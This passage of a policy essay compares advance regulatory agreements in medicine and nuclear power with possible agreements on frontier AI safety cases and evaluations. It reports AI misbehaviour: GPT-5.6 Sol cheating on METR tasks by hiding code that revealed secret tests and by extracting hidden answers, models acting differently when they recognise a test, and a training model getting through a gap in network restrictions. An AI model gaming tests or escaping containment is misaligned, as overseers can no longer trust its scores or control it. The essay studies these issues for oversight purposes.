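FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* gives the main objection to such withdrawals, which is that each one makes the agreements less valuable, particularly when the study is complete or nearly so. That is true, but holding the FDA to an endpoint it no longer believed in would have left patients to bear the consequences of the error. AI evaluations have a similar weakness, since a score on laboratory tasks is also a stand-in for harm in the world. A regulator would need to be able to leave an agreement if the score proved a poor guide to that harm, even if the developer had kept all its promises.

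### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

The maker of an AI-enabled medical device may want to retrain it every few months after approval, whereas a drug stays the same. Normally the maker must apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans, which specify future changes and the tests for them. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a maker that follows its approved plan doesn't have to apply again for those changes.

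The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

A company that sells software to check photographs of moles for signs of skin cancer might write a plan that covers retraining on new photographs and adding support for a new camera. For each change, the company would specify the data, the retraining procedure, the test, the minimum score and how it would tell doctors about the update. If a retrained version reached the minimum score, the company could release it without asking the FDA again. The plan could not cover diagnosing a different disease, because the changes must stay within the device's intended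 use.

The August 2025 guidance replaced the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which recommended a limited number of specific changes, each tied to a particular test. The test data were to be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. If a company departed from its plan, the device would generally become "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA could seek to seize it or stop its sale. If the company followed the plan, the agency did not intend to review the adequacy of the changes again.

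A long series of permitted changes could still take a device far from the one that officials first examined. Congress dealt with part of this problem for devices that reach the market because their manufacturers show they are equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A changed version can serve as the comparison once the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

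These plans go further than a special protocol assessment because the regulator has in effect decided in advance that a passing result leads straight to release. This is reasonable when the maker can list the changes and the device's purpose stays the same. A frontier developer might be able to describe a new misuse filter this precisely, but could hardly list the abilities that a much larger training run would produce.

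### Reviewing a reactor design once

In Britain's Generic Design Assessment, regulators examine a reactor design before anyone applies to build it on a particular site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers safety and security, and the environmental regulators consider waste and discharges. The law doesn't require this assessment, but a reactor's designer can request it in order to find expensive problems before construction starts.

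The regulators and the designer first agree on the scope and timetable. The regulators then check whether the fundamentals of the design could meet British requirements, and finally examine the detailed safety case and its evidence. If ONR is satisfied, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation, which lasts ten years.

The operator still needs a licence for the site and further permissions during construction and commissioning. ONR has to consider local flooding and earthquakes, the supply of cooling water, emergency arrangements, and whether the operator's organisation is competent to run the plant. The operator also has to resolve some technical questions left over from the design assessment. Sizewell C in Suffolk, for example, largely copies the design of Hinkley Point C in Somerset, but it needed its own site licence, which ONR granted in May 2024.

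The assessment is slow and is useful only if somebody uses the design. ONR accepted the Chinese-designed HPR1000 in February 2022, after about five years of work, and nobody has started building one in Britain. An AI regulator would do better to agree on things that remain useful after a model is replaced, such as a test or a type of safeguard.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already works at this smaller scale. A company can send it a topical report on one safety subject, such as a computer program that calculates how hot the fuel would get in an accident. NRC staff question the company, then write an evaluation that accepts the method within stated limits. Plant operators can then cite the approved report instead of proving the method from scratch.

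Each operator must show that its own plant falls within the limits. A program that NRC staff accepted for one type of fuel may be unreliable for another, even if nobody has found an error in it. If the NRC changes its rules or criteria enough to undermine its earlier conclusion, it expects the report's owner or the operators using it to revise the method or justify continuing to use it.

The NRC's emergency cooling rules also cover errors in accepted methods. Under section 50.46, operators must report errors that affect the calculated temperature of the fuel's metal casing, normally once a year. If the errors and changes add up to more than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, the operator must report within 30 days and propose a schedule for reanalysis or other action. Setting a threshold in advance avoids some of the argument that Eaton and the IRS took to court over whether the company's errors were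 material. A regulator can set one only when it knows how large an error matters.

### Goals and rules

How much the regulator and operator have to agree on depends on how the regulator writes its rules. Prescriptive rules state what the operator must do or which calculation it must use, while goal-setting rules state what the operator must achieve and let the operator choose a method and defend it.

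Britain moved further towards goal-setting after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that offshore operators submit safety cases, and that regulations set objectives where possible instead of prescribing solutions. ONR similarly expects a nuclear operator to show that it has reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable, but publishes no single list of equipment that would meet this standard.

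American nuclear regulation has been more prescriptive, though the two approaches often mix. For emergency cooling, the NRC set a maximum casing temperature of 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and originally specified many of the assumptions operators had to use when calculating whether they would stay within it. In 1988 the NRC kept the limit but began to let operators choose and defend their own, more realistic methods of calculation, provided they accounted for uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limit.

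Advance agreement is most useful under goal-setting regulation, where an operator without it may not learn until late in the project that the regulator finds its method unconvincing. But an operator with an agreed method may stop looking for dangers the method doesn't cover. British regulators counter this by holding the licensed operator responsible for safety even after they have accepted a design. AI developers should likewise remain responsible, especially since neither they nor their regulators can be confident that an agreed list of dangers is complete.

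### Whether injured people can still sue

The four arrangements compare as follows, with their effect on injured people's claims in the last column:

| Arrangement | What the regulator agrees | How long it lasts | Who can reopen it, and on what ground | Effect on injured people's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special protocol assessment | Critical features of one study | No fixed term; it covers the study and its use in an application | FDA, for a substantial scientific issue found after testing begins; or both sides by written consent | None by itself; even full approval of a drug often leaves claims open (*Wyeth*) |
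| Predetermined change control plan | Listed changes to a device and the tests for them | No fixed term | The maker, by applying for a revised plan; the FDA can act if the maker departs from the plan | Depends partly on how the device reached the market (*Riegel*) |
| Generic Design Assessment | A reactor design, apart from matters specific to a site | Ten years | ONR, if design changes or new information raise safety concerns | None by itself; the operator's statutory duty to compensate remains |
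| Topical report | A method or design feature, within stated limits | Usually no fixed term | NRC, if new criteria or information undermine its conclusion | None by itself; separate nuclear liability law applies |

For American medical products, the last column is based largely on two Supreme Court decisions that reached opposite results. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure. The catheter had premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review for devices. The Court held 8–1 that federal law blocked state-law claims that the approved device should have been safer or labeled differently.

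Diana Levine lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinician injected her with the anti-nausea drug Phenergan. She sued the drug's maker, Wyeth, arguing that it should have warned more strongly about that method of injection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that she could sue even though the FDA had approved the drug's label.

The main difference was that in 1976 Congress had barred states from adding to or departing from federal safety requirements for devices, but it had passed no equivalent rule for prescription drugs. The Court also noted that Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for FDA permission, so the approved label was only a minimum.

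Under *Riegel*, patients can still sue a maker for violating the federal requirements. If a device with premarket approval also has a change control plan, a patient could probably sue the maker for departing from the plan but not for the plan being inadequate. This is an inference, since *Riegel* did not involve such a plan. Most AI-enabled devices take the shorter route of showing equivalence to an existing device. The Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this route generally leaves state-law claims open.

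The justices also gave reasons for and against protecting approved products from lawsuits. In *Riegel*, the majority worried that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. In *Wyeth*, the majority observed that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, that manufacturers knew more about their own products, and that lawsuits could uncover hidden dangers. Both concerns apply to AI, but the argument in *Wyeth* is stronger for AI because a new regulator would depend heavily on what developers chose to show it.

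## What could be fixed in advance in an AI safety case

An AI regulator and a developer would have to agree on much the same things as the FDA and a drug company, such as what to test, what to measure and how to read the results. They would also have to agree on how hard testers must try to get the model to complete a task, which isn't an issue when measuring a patient's triglyceride level. A language model that fails a task after a simple instruction may succeed after a better one, or once it has a web browser.

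An agreement could cover:

- the model and its deployment, including the exact version, who can use it, which tools it can operate and which safeguards are running
- the threat scenarios, meaning who might cause harm, by what means and to whom
- the harm threshold, or how much extra danger is too much
- the evaluations, and the effort testers must put into drawing out the model's full ability
- the scoring rules, including how to count cheating, refusals and repeated attempts
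- a template for the argument that leads from the scores to the claim that the model is safe enough
- the independent reviewer, and what the reviewer may see and publish
- the events that reopen the agreement

The harm threshold is probably the hardest of these to write down. OpenAI set two capability levels in advance in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. Careful people could easily disagree about whether a model has reached either level, so an agreement would have to tie each level to particular test results.

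The developer would have to explain, when proposing the method, why good results would make the risk acceptable, as Buhl and colleagues require of any safety case. A weak explanation would do more damage here than in an ordinary review, because the regulator would accept it before seeing any results and could not easily reject it later.

### A cyber safety case from top to bottom

The most useful published example for this purpose comes from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (under its earlier name) and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk, even with no safeguards at all. The argument runs as follows:

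1. The main claim is that the model, if deployed, poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developer divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which experts understand from experience, and novel ones, which nobody has seen yet.
3. For conventional attacks, the developer lists threat scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked scenario, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier up.
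4. Testers give the model two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises where the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a practice system. One set is about discovering weaknesses and the other about exploiting them.
5. The model passes if it scores no higher than apprentices do.

The developer starts with the easiest attacks. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the model can't help a non-expert with those, it is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

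Most of this could go into an agreement before anyone tests the model:

| Part of the case | What the developer supplies | Could the parties agree it before testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | No unacceptable cyber risk from deployment | The wording, but not whether it is true |
| Sub-claim on conventional attacks | The model can't raise a non-expert to apprentice level | Yes, including the list of scenarios |
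| Tasks | Challenges in discovering and exploiting weaknesses | Yes, though the developer shouldn't see the actual challenges |
| Pass mark | A score no higher than the apprentices' | Yes, once testers have measured some apprentices |
| Set-up | The model working alone, with some human help, or as an assistant to a person | Yes |
| Effort | Better prompts, extra tools and further training | A minimum and a stopping rule, but not the exact prompts |
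| Result | Scores, transcripts and an independent review | No |
| Sub-claim on novel attacks | Monitoring, a plan for revising the case and a plan for taking the model offline | The plans, but not whether they will work |

Suppose each set has 40 challenges, and apprentices with an internet connection solve 14 of them on average, so the threshold is 14. The agreement would still have to cover a model that solves 20 of the discovery challenges but only 5 of the exploitation ones. The template could be read as requiring the model to score below the threshold on both sets or on just one. Under the looser reading this model would pass, although it might be very helpful to a criminal who already knew how to exploit weaknesses.

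Repeated attempts matter even more. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A patient attacker can try ten times, so a rule that counts only the first attempt would make the model look much safer than it is. In some attacks, though, a failed attempt would alert the defenders, so a limit on attempts would be fair. The parties would have to choose a limit that fits the threat scenario.

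Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks that the model performs badly. A regulator could reduce this problem by drawing the challenges at random from a larger pool that the developer had not seen. It would still need reason to think that the challenges represented real attacks. Goemans and colleagues suggest using expert opinion and experiments with people of different skill levels, but note that study volunteers may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers. The regulator should spend more time on this question than on calculating the pass mark.

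### How hard testers must try

The strength of an inability claim depends on how hard testers tried to disprove it. Under the most demanding standard that Goemans and colleagues describe, testers improve the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, add software that lets it act over many steps, and train it further on relevant examples. They refine this setup on practice tasks and stop only when they no longer see failures with trivial causes and further work brings little improvement. Less effort may be enough if the scenario assumes an unsophisticated attacker.

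The testers have to discover which prompts work, so the parties can't list them beforehand. Instead, the parties could agree on a minimum effort of, say, six weeks' work by four people, and allow the testers to stop when two rounds in a row had each added less than one solved challenge. Without such a minimum, a developer in a hurry could stop after the first disappointing round and truthfully report that the model had failed.

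Some attackers will have resources that the testers lack. For instance, a foreign intelligence agency might train the model on a private collection of software weaknesses. Goemans and colleagues propose setting a cautious threshold to allow for this. In the example above, the parties might lower the pass mark from 14 challenges to 10, so that a modest improvement after release would not bring the model up to apprentice level. They would have to guess the size of the improvement, but they could do so before they knew whether the model had scored 9 or 12.

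### Three figures for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

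GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In some cases it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
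|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

If OpenAI and a regulator had agreed on a ceiling of 24 hours but not on how to treat cheating, they could have disagreed about whether the model passed. OpenAI could cite METR's usual rule and say that it had. The regulator could reply that a model able to extract hidden answers should not be treated as incapable, and that it had failed. Both positions are reasonable, and by then each side would know which one suited it. A rule agreed in advance would have settled which figure to use and prevented this argument.

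Agreeing in advance how to count cheating would not have made the figure accurate. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement. Even under METR's usual rule, the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the time horizon could be well above the hypothetical 24-hour ceiling. If the parties had instead required the top of the interval to fall below 24 hours, the model would have failed under all three treatments of cheating. A rule for handling uncertainty would therefore have mattered more here than the rule for cheating.

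The best treatment of cheating also depends on the claim. A model that copies the answer to a long programming task hasn't shown that it could do the programming. Counting the attempt as a success exaggerates the model's ability, but counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might have managed the task without cheating. In a test of hacking skill, breaking into the test environment may itself be evidence of the dangerous ability. The safest rule would be to repair the task and run it again, and to declare the result inconclusive if cheating remained common. An inconclusive result should not count as a pass, since it is the developer who claims that the model is safe.

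METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. It did not believe that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. This seems a sensible way to handle a failed measurement, but an agreement that allowed it would have to specify who makes the judgement and what evidence they may use.

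Later in 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure for common industry limits: perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts how a text continues. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

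### What the reviewer may see and say

METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. According to METR, both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

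An agreement could make the informal understanding a contract term. The parties would list the kinds of information the developer may remove and set a deadline for its review. The reviewer would keep the right to say publicly that something was missing and whether the omission affected the conclusion.

Outside reviewers' access is just as important to fix in advance. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes a deal in which Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, but told its employees not to share certain categories of information, including model architectures. OpenAI also ran a pilot with reviewers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Companies have good commercial reasons to protect their architectures, but an architecture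 can also affect how easily people can understand and control a model. Three former OpenAI researchers say they raised this concern inside the company.

The White House discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating cyber risks but doesn't plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *View*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train its model on them. Secret scoring rules are harder to defend, since outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had held two companies to the same standard. The government is also asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. That would be too short for the six weeks of testing imagined above, unless the work began before the developer submitted the model.

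### Should everyone use the same template?

If every developer used the cyber template, a regulator could compare them point by point and see, for example, that one company had measured real apprentices while another had asked experts to guess how apprentices would do. Goemans and colleagues argue similarly that setting out the reasoning explicitly helps people find the specific points on which they disagree. Buhl and colleagues want governments to consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation, and they want reviewers to build the capacity to assess them. Reviewers would presumably learn faster if the cases resembled one another.

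The UK institute's researchers have also sketched a "control" safety case, in which the developer argues that the safeguards around a model prevent it from causing the harm, whatever its ability.

Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for starting from a finished model. They want the case to begin before the system exists and continue until the operator retires it. The early part might cover a decision to change the training so that the model learns less about weapons, or managers' discussion of whether to build an architecture whose reasoning would be harder to follow.

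They also object to making templates mandatory, which would take away the freedom that goal-setting regulation gives operators to choose their own argument. A badly done safety case becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", where people produce documents to approve a decision they have already made.

Feakins and colleagues also make the more technical criticism that, in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, no argument connects the claim about novel attacks to the evidence for it. The developer would attach its monitoring arrangements and emergency plan without having to explain why staff would spot an unfamiliar attack early enough to stop it. The criticism is fair, because Goemans and colleagues concede that harm might happen faster than the developer could notice and respond. An agreement that accepted the plans without the explanation would leave that possibility unexamined.

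Buhl and colleagues also value flexibility, which narrows the disagreement. They say that highly specific commitments may not suit more capable future systems, which are poorly understood and whose safeguards are changing fast. A reasonable compromise would be to standardise only the questions. Every developer would have to explain why its tasks stand in for real attacks, for example, but could choose how to show it. The danger of paper safety would remain, because a cautious lawyer will tell the company to answer the questions on the form and volunteer nothing else. The regulator would need to keep asking about dangers that the form omitted.

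Developers may soon do some of this standardisation themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Common templates from that body would help regulators compare companies, but they should hesitate before adopting a pass mark written by the companies that must meet it.

### What OpenAI would require before training continues

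In September 2026, OpenAI proposed structured safety documentation at an earlier stage than deployment, before a frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes what this would involve.

The documentation would cover three subjects:

- Alignment training means reducing the chance that the model learns bad behaviour. People and AI agents would check the training data and repair exercises in which the model could earn a high score by cheating.
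- Containment means keeping the model inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Staff would attack the sandbox continually to find gaps in it, and would store records of what the model did in a form that nobody could alter.
- Monitoring means watching the model as it trains. If staff did not acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run would pause automatically.

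Another staff member would then write a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team would have to reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and any of them could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check whether the case was valid. If someone discovered a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security weakness, the company would immediately start carrying out a prepared plan to pause all related training.

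The proposal also includes a duty to find out where a misaligned model's output has gone. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* gives the example of a model that has produced training data for other models or graded their work. The company would need to trace these uses to undo their effects. A pass mark for the finished model would not address this problem if the misaligned output had already shaped its successor.

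The dissent report is the best feature for a regulator to copy. A regulator reading a polished safety case has to find its weaknesses alone, but a colleague with the same access to the model can point to a test that someone dropped without saying so. The veto is less reassuring because everyone who holds it works for the company. OpenAI would make the leaders responsible for a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and reflect this in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to be careful, but they also have reasons to keep training on schedule.

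The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, both inside the company and to the public. Feakins and colleagues would presumably approve of the earlier start but dislike the separation, since they criticise a similar plan for splitting off a "pretraining safety case". OpenAI went some way towards joining the stages in November 2026, when it said that a model needs a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another to reach the public. thezvi doubts that the September guidelines would be enough but thinks they would be "miles ahead" of current practice if the company fully carried them out.

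### When the method goes out of date

An agreed test can stop working, for example by becoming too easy. METR's tasks take people up to about a day, so the tasks can't reliably distinguish a model that could complete a week-long task from one that could complete a month-long one.

A test can also turn out to have been faulty from the start. Goemans and colleagues suggested in 2024 that evaluators watch results on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, to keep up with the best techniques for drawing out a model's ability. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the set. It found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look weaker than it is, which in a safety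 evaluation could let a dangerous model pass. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a good score may be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

A model can become so capable that the inability argument no longer applies at all. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). No developer could honestly use the inability template for a model like that. It would have to argue that its safeguards would contain the model or that the model would reliably avoid doing harm, and an agreement built around apprentices and hacking challenges would be of little use.

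The simplest remedy is an expiry date, though a date alone is a poor guide because a developer might release several models in a year, or none. An agreement could use both limits from the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a year of improvements after release and a cap on further training, and end when either is reached.

The parties would also need triggers that reopen the agreement early. These would do the work of critical assumptions in tax and of the FDA's "substantial scientific issue" in drug trials:

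| Event | What the parties might agree to do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A routine retest brings the model close to the pass mark | Repeat the evaluation with more effort | The developer has a reason to retest less often |
| Someone finds a faulty task or a leaked answer | Replace the task and rerun the test | The new tasks may be easier or harder, so old and new scores don't compare |
| A new tool or technique makes the model more capable | Repeat the evaluation with the new technique | Attackers may discover it first and keep it secret |
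| Cheating exceeds an agreed rate | Treat the result as inconclusive | A more skilful model may cheat without detection |
| The model takes part in a serious attack | Restrict or withdraw it during an investigation | Somebody has already suffered the harm |

OpenAI's experience suggests that such triggers can change what a company does. After its finding about Astra on 7 August, OpenAI extended its monitoring requirements to every use of the model that involved tools. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert was about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to show that it was false, and the company expected them to pause the activity if they couldn't. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. In September, after a model in training got through a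 gap in the company's network restrictions, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

A company made these decisions about its own models, and the August changes came a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A regulator would want the trigger to come before such an attack. It would also struggle to enforce a trigger that depended on the developer's own monitoring, because the developer would usually be the first to know and would lose the most by reporting.

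More triggers would give the regulator more chances to react but make the agreement less valuable to the developer. If any new research paper could reopen the agreement, the developer would have little more certainty than without one. The parties could reserve automatic suspension for measurable events, such as a score above a stated number, and require written reasons and a short deadline for anything that needed judgement.

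Reopening the agreement also does nothing by itself about copies of the model that people are already using. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it, although Goemans and colleagues note that it has strong incentives not to. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. Before a downloadable model is released, the parties would have to look further ahead and set a more cautious pass mark, because they would have no effective way to correct a mistake afterwards.

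## Which records AI developers must make, and what false or missing records cost

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union let a frontier AI developer write its own testing method, require it to publish or submit that method, and can fine it for departing from it. None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to agree its tests with a regulator before running them. This makes it easier to punish a developer for departing from its method than for writing a weak one.

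| Law | What must exist by release | Who sees it | Highest fine for a large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework and a transparency report | The public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, framework from January 2028 | The same, plus a yearly outside audit that isn't tied to releases | The public and state officials, with redactions | Same as New York |
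| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | A safety framework and a Model Report | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California lets the developer choose

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, each of these developers must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These subjects include the developer's thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models internally.

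The law doesn't set the thresholds or name tests. A company could write that it will not release a model that solves more than 14 of 40 hacking challenges unless it adds certain safeguards. It could instead write that senior staff will weigh all the evidence. Both sentences describe an approach, but a prosecutor could prove a breach of the first much more easily. Since a company can be fined for not following its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to prefer the second.

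The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, the risk that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Developers can put all this in a system card, the report they already tend to publish with a new model.

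These are only summaries. If the developer redacts something, it must keep the unredacted information for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require it to keep transcripts, abandoned test runs or the methods it rejected. A court investigating an AI accident would probably want all three, much as a tax auditor wants to see the methods a company rejected.

The developer can also change its method, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification. A company that disliked a test result could apparently loosen the relevant threshold, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later. The FDA's cut-off for trial protocols prevents the equivalent in medicine.

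SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and for large developers the ban also covers statements about whether they followed their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation was. A company with $20 billion of annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so a single fine of that size is unlikely to change its plans. The company might worry more about a finding that it broke its own safety rules, because customers and courts would see it.

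### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

The first public dispute over these rules came within weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and as a precaution treated it as the company's first with High cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber evaluations.

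The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without other safeguards that the High rating required. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI interprets the requirement as applying only to models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that proxy tests and its internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model.

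In the system card, OpenAI had described the framework's wording as "ambiguous" and said it had "recently realized" this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, and pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

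OpenAI may have always intended this reading, but it treated the two uncertainties differently. It assumed that the model had dangerous cyber skills because it couldn't rule them out, yet it did not assume long-range autonomy, even though it admitted in the same document that it had no robust tests for it. The system card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Persistence at cyber tasks doesn't show that the model can plan sabotage, but it makes the lack of evidence of long-range autonomy less reassuring.

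If the note about ambiguity was wrong, OpenAI could still defend itself against the charge of making a misleading statement by arguing that the note was reasonable and written in good faith. SB 53 has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework, so a court would have to consider that question separately. An honest misreading might reduce the penalty for non-compliance, since the amount depends on severity, but it would not obviously remove the violation.

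In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to choose its own safety plan and be honest about it.

OpenAI gave its interpretation of the framework at the same time as the result it affected. A regulator that had agreed the framework beforehand would probably have asked what a High cyber rating triggered, and the answer would have been on file before anyone knew the rating.

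### New York adds a register and Illinois an audit

New York's law mostly follows California's, with some tighter wording. The amending text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten subjects, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A developer that took this seriously would have to write a framework outsiders could check. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

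The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which may make further rules, for example requiring developers to send it their frameworks. A large developer must file a statement naming its owners and contacts and renew it at least every two years. The statement includes no information about the safety of the developer's models. Failing to file it costs $1,000 a day.

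Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. From January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, it must hire an auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that lawmakers engrossed before final passage, describes how this works:

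1. The developer gives the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.
2. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.
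3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.
4. The developer keeps the full report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result.

The auditor mainly checks compliance, including whether the developer followed its own framework, so a company that followed a weak framework perfectly could get a clean report. The IRS's audits under a pricing agreement are just as narrow, but the IRS examines the method before signing the agreement, and Illinois doesn't require anyone to review a developer's framework in advance. The yearly timetable is another weakness, because a developer might release a model and replace it before the auditor arrives.

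The audit would still let someone outside the company regularly examine the evidence behind the published summaries, and a developer that expects this has a reason to keep its test records in order. Skipping the audit brings the same fine as breaking the framework, up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

None of these fines goes to an injured person. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits for breaches of these acts, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California has no such express bar, but only its Attorney General can seek the civil penalties. All three states leave people's rights under other laws unchanged.

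### An attack that nobody had to report

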